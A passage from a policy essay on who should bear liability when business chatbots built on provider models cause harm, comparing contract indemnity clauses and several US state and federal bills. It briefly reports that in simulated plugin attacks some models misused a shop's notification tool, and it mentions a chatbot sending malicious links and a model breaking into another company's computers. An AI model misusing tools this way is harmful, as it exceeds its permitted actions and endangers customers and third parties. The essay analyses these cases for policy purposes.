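The contract makes the shop liable for nearly all of the wardrobe claim. That seems about right when the cause is a badly labelled leaflet, but much less fair when it is a fault in the model. In the simulated plugin attacks, a few models misused the notification tool in every run, while most of the others almost never did. A shop owner can't retrain a model, and she would need some expertise even to find out that models differ in this way.

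Testing for such faults once, at the source, also takes much less work. The WordPress and commercial plugins in Kaya and colleagues' study ran perhaps 6,500 working chatbots in 2024. If every owner spent ten hours looking for faults in the underlying model, they would spend 65,000 hours in total and mostly find the same ones. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, makes a related argument in model legislation for US states. Its bill would treat developers of the most advanced models as manufacturers, partly because they are the ones able to test and safeguard the models.

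Providers can spot patterns in dangerous requests across thousands of customers, and OpenAI already monitors for such requests. Patterns in ordinary mistakes are harder for providers to spot, because businesses asked for limits on how their data is used. OpenAI's agreement allows it to use a business's data to prevent abuse, but not to improve its services unless the business explicitly agrees.

The best argument for leaving duties with the business is that it knows its users and controls the documents, the tools and the length of the chat. If the law freed businesses from responsibility, a careless toymaker would have less reason to test its toys. Providers might respond to broader liability by vetting every customer or refusing small ones.

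Alliance for the Future's *The Wrong Fix* argues the provider's case against New York's RAISE Act, a law on advanced AI models. The advocacy group objects to holding developers responsible for harms they "did not cause and could not control", and compares this to blaming Ford whenever a criminal misuses a car. The comparison works for a fraudster who misuses a model, but not for the toymaker or the shop, which use the model for the purpose OpenAI sells it for. Their situation is closer to brakes failing in normal driving, for which carmakers are held responsible.

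The law could instead divide the cost according to who caused the harm. The Future of Life Institute has drafted two versions of its proposal. Its strict liability bill (2026) makes the developer pay without proof of carelessness and exempts businesses that build on the model, although they could still face ordinary negligence claims. Under its product liability bill (2026), developers and deployers can be jointly and severally liable, so an injured person can collect the full amount from either, and the two then divide it according to their actual contribution to the harm. I think the second version fits chatbots better because so many failures have more than one cause. It would also give businesses a strong reason to log what their model received. Both bills would void contracts that make other companies cover an advanced developer's liability, as OpenAI's indemnity clause can today.

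### Bills in the US Congress

Several proposals in Congress would hold AI developers liable for harm. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would let individuals and attorneys general sue developers over defective design or a failure to warn, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. The bill counts anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered product as a developer, according to the committee's longer explanation, so a business that builds its own chatbot could be treated as a developer, much as it is in the EU. Another bill, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

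The SAFE AI Act has attracted more attention because it has a Republican backer. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) set out the plan on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block dangerous models.

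The liability rule seems aimed at cases such as a model breaking into another company's computers, which Jacobs mentions in her statement. It might also cover a chatbot that sends a malicious link through a shop's notification tool. The wardrobe case is less clear, because giving a customer a wrong answer isn't obviously an "action" against her.

The draft would leave states free to pass stronger laws. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply before the summer of 2028. Its effect on small businesses would depend partly on whether the final text stops developers from passing the cost back through their contracts.
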